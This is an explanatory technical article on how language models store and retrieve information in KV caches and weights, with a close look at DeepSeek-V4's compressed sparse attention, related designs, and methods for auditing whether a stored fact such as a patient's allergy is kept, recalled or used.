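# Compressed memory in language models: how it is stored and retrieved, and how far it can be audited

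## How language models store and retrieve information, and what an audit must establish

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. The information it uses, whether learned in training or read in the current conversation or document, must be stored in the machine as numbers. Storing and moving these numbers accounts for much of the cost of running a model, so developers compress them. No person can read the resulting arrays, so it takes experiments to find out whether a model still stores a patient's name, or whether an instruction on page 3 affected the answer on page 90.

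### Tokens, layers and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers or derived from them. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token keeps its own vector throughout. Each layer reads the vector, computes a correction and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

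Each layer has two parts, a feed-forward part and attention. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately, with no access to other tokens. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix of learned numbers (the weights), applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *SweetSpot* (2026), a paper on the energy use of running models, notes that most of the weights in large models are in the feed-forward parts. Attention moves information from one token to another.

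From each token's vector, attention computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The key works as a label and the value as the content that goes with it. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, its own included, and takes a sum of the values in which better matches weigh more:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

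Here $q$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, longer vectors would give larger scores, and nearly all the weight would go to one token.

In this example with invented numbers, the model is processing "she" in the three-token sequence "Ada said she", with $d = 4$ and the query (1, 1, 1, 1).

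| Token | Key | q·k | q·k / 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0, 0, 0) |
| said | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 10, 0, 0) |
| she | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0, 10, 0) |

The output is about (6.7, 0.9, 2.4, 0), mostly the value of "Ada". Deleting the entry for "Ada" changes the remaining weights to 0.27 and 0.73 and the output to (0, 2.7, 7.3, 0). The weights add up to one whatever the store contains, so nothing in the new output shows that an entry is missing.

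Deleting the entry for "Ada" also leaves traces of it in the entries of later tokens. From the second layer up, the keys and values of "said" and "she" are computed from vectors into which attention has already mixed information from "Ada". An audit that checks only a token's own entry will miss these traces.

A real layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, using attention heads that each have their own weights for computing queries, keys and values.

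### Two places to keep information

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) distinguishes what a model got from training, which is stored in its weights, from what it got from the current input, which is stored in its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. This division is rough but sufficient here. The weights normally stay fixed after training and are the same for every user. The activations last as long as the conversation, or as long as the operator keeps them.

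A language model can store some of its activations in a KV cache instead of computing them again at every step. These activations are each token's keys and values, which do not change when more text arrives because a token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many kinds of memory mechanisms but excludes ordinary pretrained weights, even though weights encode knowledge. An audit must account for them. If a model still names the capital of France after the sentence stating it has been wiped from the cache, the answer probably came from the weights, and the experiment provides no evidence about the cache. Tests of context memory therefore need facts that could not have been in the training data, which in practice means invented ones.

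### What the cache costs

Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of the cache in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

Models of about eight billion weights commonly have 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Such a model needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, where the first 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. A text of a million tokens therefore needs about 131 GB, while the model's weights take up about 16 GB at the same precision. Larger models need more per token. Li and colleagues work with roughly 320 KiB for a model of 70 billion weights, and *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives 500 KB for Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights.

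The cache in the example uses just over a million bits for each token, while picking a token out of a vocabulary of 130,000 takes only 17. The comparison is a little unfair, because a cache entry also holds the results of computation over the preceding text. Still, it helps explain why engineers expect they can compress the cache a good deal without harm.

The model above already saves memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Four query heads share each pair here, which cuts the cache to a quarter of what the original transformer design would need. In that design every query head has its own key head and value head, so with 32 of each the model would need 524,288 bytes a token and 524 GB for a million tokens. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) tried grouped-query attention on T5-XXL, an older Google model.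 They averaged the key and value heads within each group and then trained the converted model for a further 5% of its original training.

With the full set of heads, the model scored 47.2 on average over seven datasets for summarisation, translation and question answering, and took 1.51 seconds per sample. With eight groups, it scored 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds. With a single key-value head for all queries, it scored 46.6 and took 0.24 seconds. So sharing heads barely lowered the scores on these tasks. But the inputs were at most 2,048 tokens long, and Ainslie and colleagues call their summarisation metric flawed. The experiment did not test whether shared heads make it harder to recall one fact from a very long text.

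Models are limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, as well as by capacity. A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time and reads the entire cache again for every token. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic with each number it loads, since one weight serves many tokens. Decoding does so little that the processor has to wait for data, so bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate the answer.

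Li and colleagues put that rate at 1 to 5 terabytes a second for the memory on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most of these models. Even at 5 terabytes a second, reading 131 GB takes 26 milliseconds, which limits the example model to about 38 tokens a second, not counting the time to read its weights. A model that generates $T$ tokens after a prompt of $S$ tokens reads a total of $TS + T(T-1)/2$ cached positions. For a 70-billion-weight model that writes 32,000 tokens after a prompt of 128,000, these reads total about 1.5 petabytes.

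Operators can process many requests together so that they share each read of the weights. But each request has its own cache, which must be read separately, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Better hardware seems unlikely to solve this soon. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) note that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to widen.

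### Ways to save, and the readable alternative

Engineers have taken four approaches to this problem. First, a model can keep fewer entries in its cache by discarding or merging some tokens' keys and values, as DeepSeek-V4 does when it attends over compressed groups of tokens. Second, it can keep every entry but store each number in fewer bits. Third, it can replace the growing cache in some layers with a recurrent state, a fixed-size array that each new token updates. Qwen3.5 combines this with ordinary attention. The fourth approach, Engram, leaves the cache unchanged but saves computation in the network by using the most recent tokens to look up vectors in a table.

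According to Zhoubian and colleagues, a cache preserves individual tokens faithfully but grows with the text, while a recurrent state can cover a very long text because it compresses heavily. For an auditor, an ordinary cache offers somewhere to start looking because every entry belongs to a known position in the text, whereas all the tokens in a recurrent state share the same numbers.

Retrieval-augmented generation avoids much of this by storing documents as readable text. A search program looks through a database for passages that match the user's question and copies them into the prompt, where the model reads them like any other text. Anyone with access can read the database, search it for a name, delete a record and log which passages the program fetched for each answer. However, the model must process every retrieved passage as tokens in prefill and hold it in its cache, and Ma and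 Patterson count the method among the trends that make models harder to serve. Many systems also represent each passage by a single vector, and Badger cites earlier findings that such search does far worse than classic search algorithms at matching a query to lists. Once a passage has entered the cache, reading the copy in the database is not enough to establish what the model did with it.

### Stored, recallable, used

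Suppose a hospital's AI assistant reads a long patient record that mentions a penicillin allergy. The allergy is stored if someone with access to the model's internal numbers can decode it from them. It is recallable if the model reports it when asked. It is used if it changes what the model does, such as which antibiotic it suggests. Recall and use can occur separately. A model might report the allergy when asked but still recommend penicillin, or it might avoid penicillin and then answer that the record mentions no allergy.

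The usual test for storage is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. To test for a stored allergy, they would run the model on many records, some with an allergy and some without, train the probe on part of them and check it on the rest. A failure is inconclusive because a different probe or layer might succeed. The probe may also succeed by detecting something that merely goes along with the allergy, such as the style in which doctors write up allergic patients. Controls are essential, as an experiment by Badger shows. Badger froze a small transformer trained on next-token prediction and trained a second network to reconstruct 512-token inputs from the last token's top-layer vector alone. The second network got 5.0% of the tokens right, but the same method got 4.7% with an untrained transformer, so the 5.0% is little evidence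 that the trained model had stored the text. The method can detect a real memory, since it got 33.5% with a transformer trained to reproduce its input. These results concern only one vector, and the KV cache, which keeps keys and values for every token at every layer, may hold far more.

However good its controls, a probe reads the numbers in its own way. The model may never read them that way at all.

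Researchers can test recall by asking the model questions. For long texts they often use a needle test, which hides one fact in the text and asks the model for it. A right answer may be a guess or may come from the weights rather than the text. A wrong answer or a refusal does not prove that the fact is absent, because the result depends heavily on the wording of the question. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training data word for word when the model is larger, the passage occurred more often in training, or the prompt is longer. Someone who checks a deletion by asking questions may therefore miss a passage that a longer prompt would bring out.

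To test whether a model uses a stored fact, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they replace or remove part of the model's internal state and see whether the output changes. Deleting "Ada" above was a simple example. With the hospital record, a researcher could swap in cache entries computed from a record that differs only in the allergy, and compare the prescriptions. Swapping is usually more reliable than deleting, because deletion can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal operation, which may itself change the output. Even if the output doesn't change, the model may still use the fact, because the entries of later tokens may hold a second copy, or the fact may matter only to requests the researcher did not try.

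### Two studies of knowledge in ordinary weights

Storage and recall are distinct even in a model's trained weights, its simplest form of memory. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) try to measure storage without relying on what a model can be made to output. They argue that producing a string does not prove that the model memorised it, since a model that gives the value of 2 to the power of 100 may have calculated it. They count a text as memorised to the extent that the model's predictions help compress it further than a reference model could, where the reference model represents general knowledge of the patterns in such texts.

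Morris and colleagues separated memorisation from general knowledge by training small GPT-style transformers, with about 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits that no rule could predict. A model's probabilities for a sequence give the number of bits still needed to encode it, and the difference from 704 is the amount the model has memorised. As the number of training sequences grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the model's size, averaging 3.51 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Doubling the precision therefore increased storage by only 9%. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible weights. At about 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights could hold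 some 3.6 GB, though this extrapolates to a model 400 times larger than the largest in the experiment.

On real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity filled up, then shifted towards general patterns. With a large enough training set, they completed passages from it word for word no more often than passages they had never seen, so a successful extraction at that point is not evidence of memorisation. In some cases, a simple test on the model's prediction error distinguished training passages from new ones with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, even though the model reproduced none of them. The weights therefore held some information about those passages that prompting did not extract.

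*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests facts one at a time. For each question, it collects correct and incorrect answers, then measures the share of all correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. The ranking can be external, based on the probability the model gives to an answer or to the word "True" when prompted to check it, or internal, based on a linear probe of the model's state after it has processed the question and answer. The paper says a model has "hidden knowledge" if the probe ranks answers better than every external method.

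They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the true answer if it had not come up. They trained the probe on a separate set of questions. It beat the outside methods for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions the figure was 7.2%.

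One example in the study is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared among the sampled answers. The probe ranked it first, but with a score of only 0.465, so the same probe used as a yes-or-no classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected it. The study establishes that the probe orders candidate answers better, which is a weaker result than being able to read a fact from the model.

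A recurring concern is that probes of this sort detect a model's uncertainty rather than the fact itself. Gekhman and colleagues guard against this by ranking many answers to the same question, which seems reasonable. Their training data also help, because the correct examples were answers that the model had given as its first choice. A probe that had only learned to favour likely answers should therefore have ranked the never-sampled ones low. The all-or-nothing figures of 9% and 7.2% are more fragile than the average, because a single marking error can change the result for a whole question.

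In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) later measured the same gap without a probe. They consider it an open question how reliably internal measures show that a model holds a fact, and they had no access to the internals of commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when allowed to reason first.

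Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since one success is enough for a fact to count as "encoded" and one failure is enough to rule out "known". But the definitions don't explain all of it. When thinking-optimised models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with 5–20% of those they had not encoded, as one would expect if the encoded facts were there to be found. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may often be knowledge for which nobody has yet found the right prompt. If so, a direct question is a poor way to certify that a fact is gone.

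None of these experiments tested whether the model uses the information it stores. Testing this requires changing the model's internal states and seeing whether its answers change. Gekhman and colleagues mention earlier work in which such an intervention steered a model to correct answers where it had previously failed. Their own study did not include one, so we don't know whether Gemma ever uses whatever the probe picked up about the Volvo bus.

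## DeepSeek-V4: attention over compressed groups of tokens

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published the weights of DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026. The model accepts up to a million tokens and comes in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Most entries in the model's cache merge several tokens, and in about half of the layers a small search component selects which merged entries each new token reads. Merging shrinks the cache to a tenth or less of what DeepSeek's previous model needed, but it also makes it harder to tell which words the model read.

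### Smaller entries, then a search

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its V2 model, replaces the keys and values of a layer's heads with one shorter vector per token. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes it as a low-rank projection, which means that the keys and values of all heads have to pass through a vector with far fewer numbers than they have together:

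$$c_t = W_{\text{down}}\,h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K\,c_t, \qquad v_t = W_V\,c_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, $c_t$ is the vector that goes into the cache, and the $W$s are learned matrices, with a separate $W_K$ and $W_V$ for each head. Because $q\cdot(W_K c_t)$ equals $(W_K^{\top}q)\cdot c_t$, the model can convert the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors, without rebuilding the keys. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, puts the stored vector at 1,152 bytes, compared with 4,096 bytes per token and layer for the eight-billion-weight model in the previous section.

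Each of these vectors still belongs to one token, so an auditor can start by examining the vector for a particular token, though few people seem to have done so. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) came out two years after latent attention was introduced and describes itself as the first interpretability study of the method. It trains probes on the compressed vectors and compares them with probes on the residual stream. It also corrupts single positions and measures the disruption, but it doesn't carry out the fuller procedure of restoring the original values one at a time.

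Latent attention left the amount of reading unchanged, since each new token still read every earlier one. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) added to the existing design through further training, limits this with a "lightning indexer". The indexer is a cheap second attention mechanism that only searches. It gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j a_{t,j}\,\max\!\left(0,\;q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\right)$$

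The sum runs over the indexer's own heads. Each head's query $q_{t,j}$ and weight $a_{t,j}$ come from the current token, and $k_s$ is a small key that the model stores only for searching. Ordinary attention then reads the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, about 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

According to Zan and colleagues, DeepSeek first froze the model and trained the indexer to match the attention weights summed over all heads, then trained the two together. A token that only one head relies on contributes little to that sum, so the indexer can match the sum well and still miss the token.

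V3.2 reduces how much of the cache each query reads, but not the size of the cache. Every token's vector stays in it, so a token that one query skips is still available to the next. The indexer also has to score the whole text for every new token, which took 26% of a layer's attention time at 4,000 tokens and 90% at a million on Zan and colleagues' hardware. V4 shortens both the cache and the list that the indexer has to search.

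### Compressed sparse attention: four tokens per entry

Merging happens while the model reads the text, before it has seen any question that comes later. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives the procedure. For each token, the layer computes two candidate vectors of 512 numbers, $C^a$ and $C^b$, and two matching sets of scores, $Z^a$ and $Z^b$, all by multiplying the token's vector by learned matrices. After every fourth token it merges eight candidates into one entry: the $C^a$ vectors of the latest four tokens and the $C^b$ vectors of the four before them. Counting from zero, entry $i$ is

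$$E_i=\sum_{j=4i}^{4i+3}S^a_j\odot C^a_j\;+\sum_{j=4i-4}^{4i-1}S^b_j\odot C^b_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. To get the merging weights $S$, the layer adds a learned bias for each place in the group to the scores $Z$, then exponentiates and normalises them so that the eight weights add up to one. It does this separately for each of the 512 numbers. An entry could therefore take its first number almost entirely from "penicillin" and its second from "allergic".

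DeepSeek-V4's compressor produces one entry for every four tokens, but each entry draws on eight tokens, and each token contributes to two entries. This overlap matters when someone tries to delete a token. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a blog post by the company that hosts the released weights, says that the compressor collapses every four tokens into one entry, which is right only as a ratio.

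The layer merges the indexer's keys in the same way. When a new token arrives, 64 indexer heads score every merged key with V3.2's formula, and the layer selects the 1,024 highest-scoring entries in V4-Pro or the top 512 in V4-Flash. Each selected entry serves as both key and value for all the layer's query heads.

A token cannot read the merged entry for its own group, because that entry would contain information from later tokens. Recent tokens also tend to matter most for predicting the next one. For both reasons, every layer keeps the latest 128 tokens as uncompressed entries, and each query reads this sliding window together with the merged entries it selected.

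V4 makes one further change to the attention formula. Each head has a learned number $z$ that adds to the denominator:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{e^{z}+\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ measures how well the query matches entry $i$. V4's weights don't have to add up to one, unlike the remaining weights after the deletion in the "Ada" example, so a head can contribute almost nothing when no entry matches the query well.

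The indexer's choice depends on the current query, so it may skip an entry for one token and pick it for the next. If merging loses a dosage, however, no later query can recover it from that entry, because the merging weights depend only on the text.

### Heavily compressed attention: 128 tokens per entry

The other mechanism merges far more and does no searching. It has one set of candidates and scores, and its groups do not overlap:

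$$E_i=\sum_{j=128i}^{128i+127}S_j\odot C_j$$

Each query reads all of these entries, plus its own sliding window. The two kinds of layer alternate. V4-Flash has 43 layers, and the first two have only a sliding window. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), by researchers who ran the released weights, counts 21 layers with the indexer and 20 that read the 128-to-1 cache. V4-Pro has 61 layers and starts with two of the heavily compressed kind, so it has about 30 of each.

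For a text of a million tokens in V4-Pro, this gives:

| Per layer | Compressed sparse | Heavily compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Merged entries stored | 250,000 | 7,812 |
| Entries the indexer scores for each new token | 250,000 | none |
| Merged entries read for each new token | 1,024 | 7,812 |
| Uncompressed recent tokens read | 128 | 128 |
| Approximate size of the merged cache | 160 MB | 4.5 MB |

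After a million tokens, the last 64 stay in a buffer because they don't fill a group of 128. In the storage format in *DeepSeek-V4*, each entry takes 576 bytes, with 448 numbers stored at 8 bits each and 64 at 16 bits each. The indexer's key adds another 64 bytes. A heavily compressed layer reads more entries per token than a sparse one, but it needs little memory because it stores few entries.

### Savings and long-context scores

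DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its cache. For V4-Flash the figures are 10% and 7%. Attention accounts for only part of the computation, and V4-Flash also needs less computation because it uses fewer weights per token. DeepSeek also estimates that the cache is about 2% of the size a common grouped-query design would need. A rough calculation from the table supports this estimate. Thirty sparse layers and 31 heavily compressed ones need about 4.9 GB, while 61 grouped-query layers with 8 key-value heads at 16 bits would need 250 GB.

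V4's recall is harder to judge. DeepSeek ran two tests at a context length of a million tokens. OpenAI's MRCR hides several very similar items in a long conversation, and the model must retrieve a particular one. CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use, tests the model with questions about a large collection of documents. V4 can answer immediately or first write out its reasoning at one of two effort levels.

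| Score at a million tokens | No reasoning | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, MRCR | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| V4-Flash, MRCR | 37.5 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| V4-Pro, CorpusQA | 35.6 | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| V4-Flash, CorpusQA | 15.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 and 71.7 on the two tests in DeepSeek's runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3 and 53.8. The comparison within each row is more useful for an audit. V4-Pro's score on the needle test nearly doubles when the model reasons, even though the compression is the same. Much of what it failed to recall without reasoning was evidently still in its cache. One likely reason is that every reasoning token produces its own queries and triggers its own selection, which gives the model thousands of chances to pick the right entry. An auditor who tests V4's recall with reasoning switched off will therefore underestimate what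 it remembers.

The scores also fall with length. DeepSeek says retrieval is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly degrades beyond that. Hugging Face read values off DeepSeek's chart for the version of MRCR with eight hidden items, and reports accuracy above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and 0.59 at a million. DeepSeek does not explain how the 0.59 fits with the 83.5 in the table, which may be an average that includes shorter texts. The lower figure seems the safer guide to performance at full length.

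All of these measurements come from the developer. Outside researchers have tested V3.2's indexer, which selects single tokens. *MISA* (2026) ran needle tests on V3.2 at lengths up to 128,000 tokens and treated the original indexer as the upper bound for its own variants, which use less compute. One rival method first discards whole blocks of 128 tokens, and it sometimes discarded the block containing the needle.

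Needle tests are also the easiest case for a model that reads a fixed number of entries. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) measured how widely a single attention head spreads its weight in a model with full attention. For a needle question, two tokens received 96.6% of the weight. For the word "Galápagos" in another text, the head spread its weight over many related words. The top 4,000 tokens held only about 75% of it, and reaching 90% took about 8,000. A model trained with a fixed limit may learn to manage with less, as V4 presumably has to. Still, a good needle score is weak evidence that a model can handle questions whose answer is scattered over the whole text.

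### V4.1-Flash: one cache for several layers

In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion weights plus an Engram table. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report, gives a cache size of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. This agrees with the figure of 890 MB that circulates for a million tokens, though the figure is DeepSeek's own. It includes the merged entries and the indexer's keys but not the sliding windows. Those hold 128 tokens in each of 40 layers, which adds about 3 MB regardless of text length if the entries are as large as V4's.

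Most of the saving comes from sharing entries between layers. Some layers compute and store their own merged entries. Others reuse an earlier layer's entries but run their own search over them, and the rest reuse the earlier layer's selection as well. DeepSeek also stores the shared entries in 4 bits per number.

Dividing the model into a lower half, the encoder, and an upper half, the decoder, saves computation. The decoder computes its merged entries from the encoder's output, so most prompt tokens never pass through the upper 20 layers. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) points out that this arrangement does not reduce the cache by itself. The division does affect probing, because most tokens in a long prompt have no upper-layer states to probe.

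In V4, every old token contributes, through heavily compressed attention, to some entry that every query reads, however faintly. V4.1-Flash drops this kind of attention, so old text reaches a new token's attention only through a search. DeepSeek narrows this search further in the decoder. The first decoder layer that searches scores all entries and selects a pool of the most promising blocks. Later decoder layers can search only within that pool, which is chosen anew for each token. In DeepSeek's example, the pool has 2,048 blocks of 8 entries, or 16,384 entries. If each entry covers four tokens, the pool covers 6.6% of a million-token text.

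This looks like the block filter that lost needles in the tests on V3.2, and the risk is similar. But V4.1-Flash rates each block by its highest-scoring entry, so one strong match is enough to keep the block. DeepSeek also trained the later layers with the restriction in place.

### What the model can no longer attend to

Once a token is more than 128 positions back, V4 has no entry for it alone. Late in a long hospital record, the model can't attend separately to the word "penicillin" on an early page. Two entries mix the word with its neighbours, and the model can attend to either one if the indexer picks it in that layer for the token being processed. The model can also attend to a heavily compressed entry that combines the word with 127 other tokens.

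The information may also reach the model by other routes. While "penicillin" was in the sliding window, the tokens after it could read it directly and copy information from it into their own vectors, so their merged entries may now hold the allergy. Each layer can repeat this copying and move the information up to 128 tokens further. In V4-Pro this could in theory carry a fact about 7,800 tokens, although DeepSeek cites earlier work that found the effective reach of such chains to be much shorter. Each sparse layer in V4 also runs its own search, so a later layer may find an entry that an earlier one missed. And if the model has written "the patient is allergic to penicillin" in its reasoning, it can read that sentence instead of the record.

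The uncompressed entries may also remain on disk after the model stops using them, because operators often save caches to avoid processing the same opening text twice. DeepSeek describes three ways of handling the sliding-window entries when this happens. The first stores them for every token, which takes about eight times as much space as the merged entries. The second saves only those for the last 128 tokens at regular intervals, and the third saves none and recomputes them. Under the first option, separate entries for old tokens stay on disk long after the model has lost the ability to attend to those entries. The operator's choice of option therefore affects how long private text survives.

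### What indexers select and what merging loses

Zan and colleagues provide rare data on which tokens an indexer selects. Their own model uses a version of DeepSeek's indexer. They gave it a list of 78 lines, each pairing two random codes, and asked for the code paired with a given one. In the layer they examined most closely, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in the line containing the answer, favouring the two codes, compared with an average of 22% across all lines. In four layers, full attention would have placed 95–98% of its weight on the selected tokens.

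This result is encouraging but is weak evidence about V4. It comes from one prompt of about 6,000 tokens, of which the model could read 2,048, or a third. At a million tokens, by contrast, V4-Pro's sparse layers read only 0.4% of the merged entries. The 95–98% figure is also an average over heads, so it could hide failures in a few of them.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Lost in a Few Heads*, found this kind of failure in several other sparse models. These models divide the text into blocks, summarise the keys of each block, and read only the blocks whose summary matches the query. Five models, four of them from one family, lost needles because of the same three heads. Those heads did attend to the needle, but each block's summary was the plain average of its keys, which diluted the key of the one token that mattered. As an invented example, if one key in a block of 64 would score 16 and the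 others zero, the average scores 0.25. In Qwen3-8B with a different selection method, letting 18 of 288 key-value heads read everything raised accuracy on a test with several needles from 29.8% to 97.7%.

Changing what the models read changed their answers, which is causal evidence that the selection was at fault. The repair worked because the models had kept every token's own key and value. V4 does not keep these for every token, so letting its sparse layers read all 250,000 entries would not recover detail lost in merging. On the other hand, V4 learns its merging weights and can give an important token most of the weight, which a plain average cannot. No published study seems to measure how much V4's merged entries preserve about single tokens, so nobody outside DeepSeek can say which of these considerations matters more. The model's weights are public, so it would not be hard for researchers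 to test this by training probes on the merged entries to identify each of the eight tokens, with the controls described earlier.

### Logs, weights and deletions

An operator can log which entries are selected. For V4-Pro, the log would record 1,024 entry numbers in each of about 30 layers for every generated token. At 4 bytes a number, the log for a 32,000-token answer would take up 3.9 GB, not much less than the million-token cache. That is manageable for an investigation but large for routine use.

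If such a log shows that no sparse layer selected the two "penicillin" entries during an answer, then no sparse layer read them. The heavily compressed layers still read the word's 128-token entry, however, and later entries may hold a copy. The log also doesn't show whether a selected entry mattered. Zan and colleagues' indexer selected more than a fifth of the tokens in an average line, and nearly all of those lines were irrelevant.

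Attention weights are the next thing an auditor might look at. Even with full attention they are imperfect evidence, because a token's key and value already contain information from earlier tokens. Merging adds a separate problem. For a heavily compressed layer, the part of the output that comes from merged entries is

$$\sum_i w_i E_i=\sum_i\sum_{j\in\text{group }i} w_i\,S_j\odot C_j$$

An auditor who logs the merging weights $S$, the attention weights $w$, and the factor by which V4 rescales each entry before reading it can split this sum into one vector per token. But $w_i$ itself can't be split this way. It depends on how well the query matches the whole entry, and the layer adds up the tokens' contributions to that match and exponentiates the sum. If two tokens contribute 2 each, the entry's term in the formula is $e^4$, or 54.6. Either token alone would have given $e^2$, or 7.4. The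 separate terms add up to only 14.8, and no rule determines which token should get credit for the rest. A report that the model put 30% of its attention on the word "penicillin" therefore has no clear meaning here, because the weight belongs to the whole group of tokens.

Merging also makes interventions coarser. To remove one old token from a sparse layer, a researcher has to delete both entries that contain it, which together draw on 12 tokens. In a heavily compressed layer, the smallest deletion covers 128 tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* restricted both kinds of layer on the released V4-Flash weights. It had the model specify which parts of its context were needed and limited both the indexer and the 128-to-1 cache to those parts. A researcher could use a similar mask to hide a chosen passage and see whether the answer changes.

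Swapping in a cache built from an altered text is still the better method, but the replacement word must have the same number of tokens as the original. One extra token would shift every later group by one place, so every later entry would merge a different set of tokens. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026), an engineering paper on generating text faster, reports a related difficulty. The validity of V4's cache depends on the text from which the model built it, and the cache is not a set of independent entries for single tokens.

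When V4.1-Flash reloads a saved cache, it rebuilds the sliding-window entries only approximately, by reprocessing the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek found that this hardly affects performance, but the restored state differs slightly from the one that produced the original answer. If a researcher reloads a cache to investigate an old answer, a small difference between two runs may therefore come from the reloading rather than from the researcher's change.

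### MemOnce: one retrieval for all layers

V4 runs a new search in every sparse layer for every token. V4.1-Flash shares some of these searches between layers. *MemOnce* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) takes this sharing furthest. It searches its long-term memory once for each input, such as a user's question, and uses the result in every attention layer for the whole answer.

MemOnce processes past text in segments. From each segment it keeps only the final-layer vectors of the last eighth of the tokens, on the assumption that these have absorbed the content of the rest. A million tokens leave 125,000 vectors in a memory bank, which can sit in ordinary computer memory or on disk. When a new input $x$ arrives, the model turns the final-layer vector of its last token into a search vector $\phi(x)$ and compares it with a similar vector for each chunk $m$ of the bank:

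$$\text{score}(m)=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(m)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(m)\rVert}$$

It loads the 64 highest-scoring chunks and adds a window of the most recent memory vectors. Small networks, one set per attention layer, then turn them all into keys and values.

Nie and colleagues adapted Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and tested it on five sets of questions about histories of 4,000 to a million tokens. MemOnce averaged 60.1, while the original model averaged 54.3 with the full text in its context. MemOnce did better on four sets and slightly worse on LoCoMo, whose questions are about long conversations. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, since the adapted model had extra training for memory tasks and the original apparently had none. Nie and colleagues also report that the cache is 1,313 times smaller at a million tokens, about 25 MB compared with over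 32 GB for the original. That figure covers only the part in GPU memory, and the bank still grows with the text. They have not trained a model larger than a billion weights from scratch with this design, and they leave complex agent tasks to future work.

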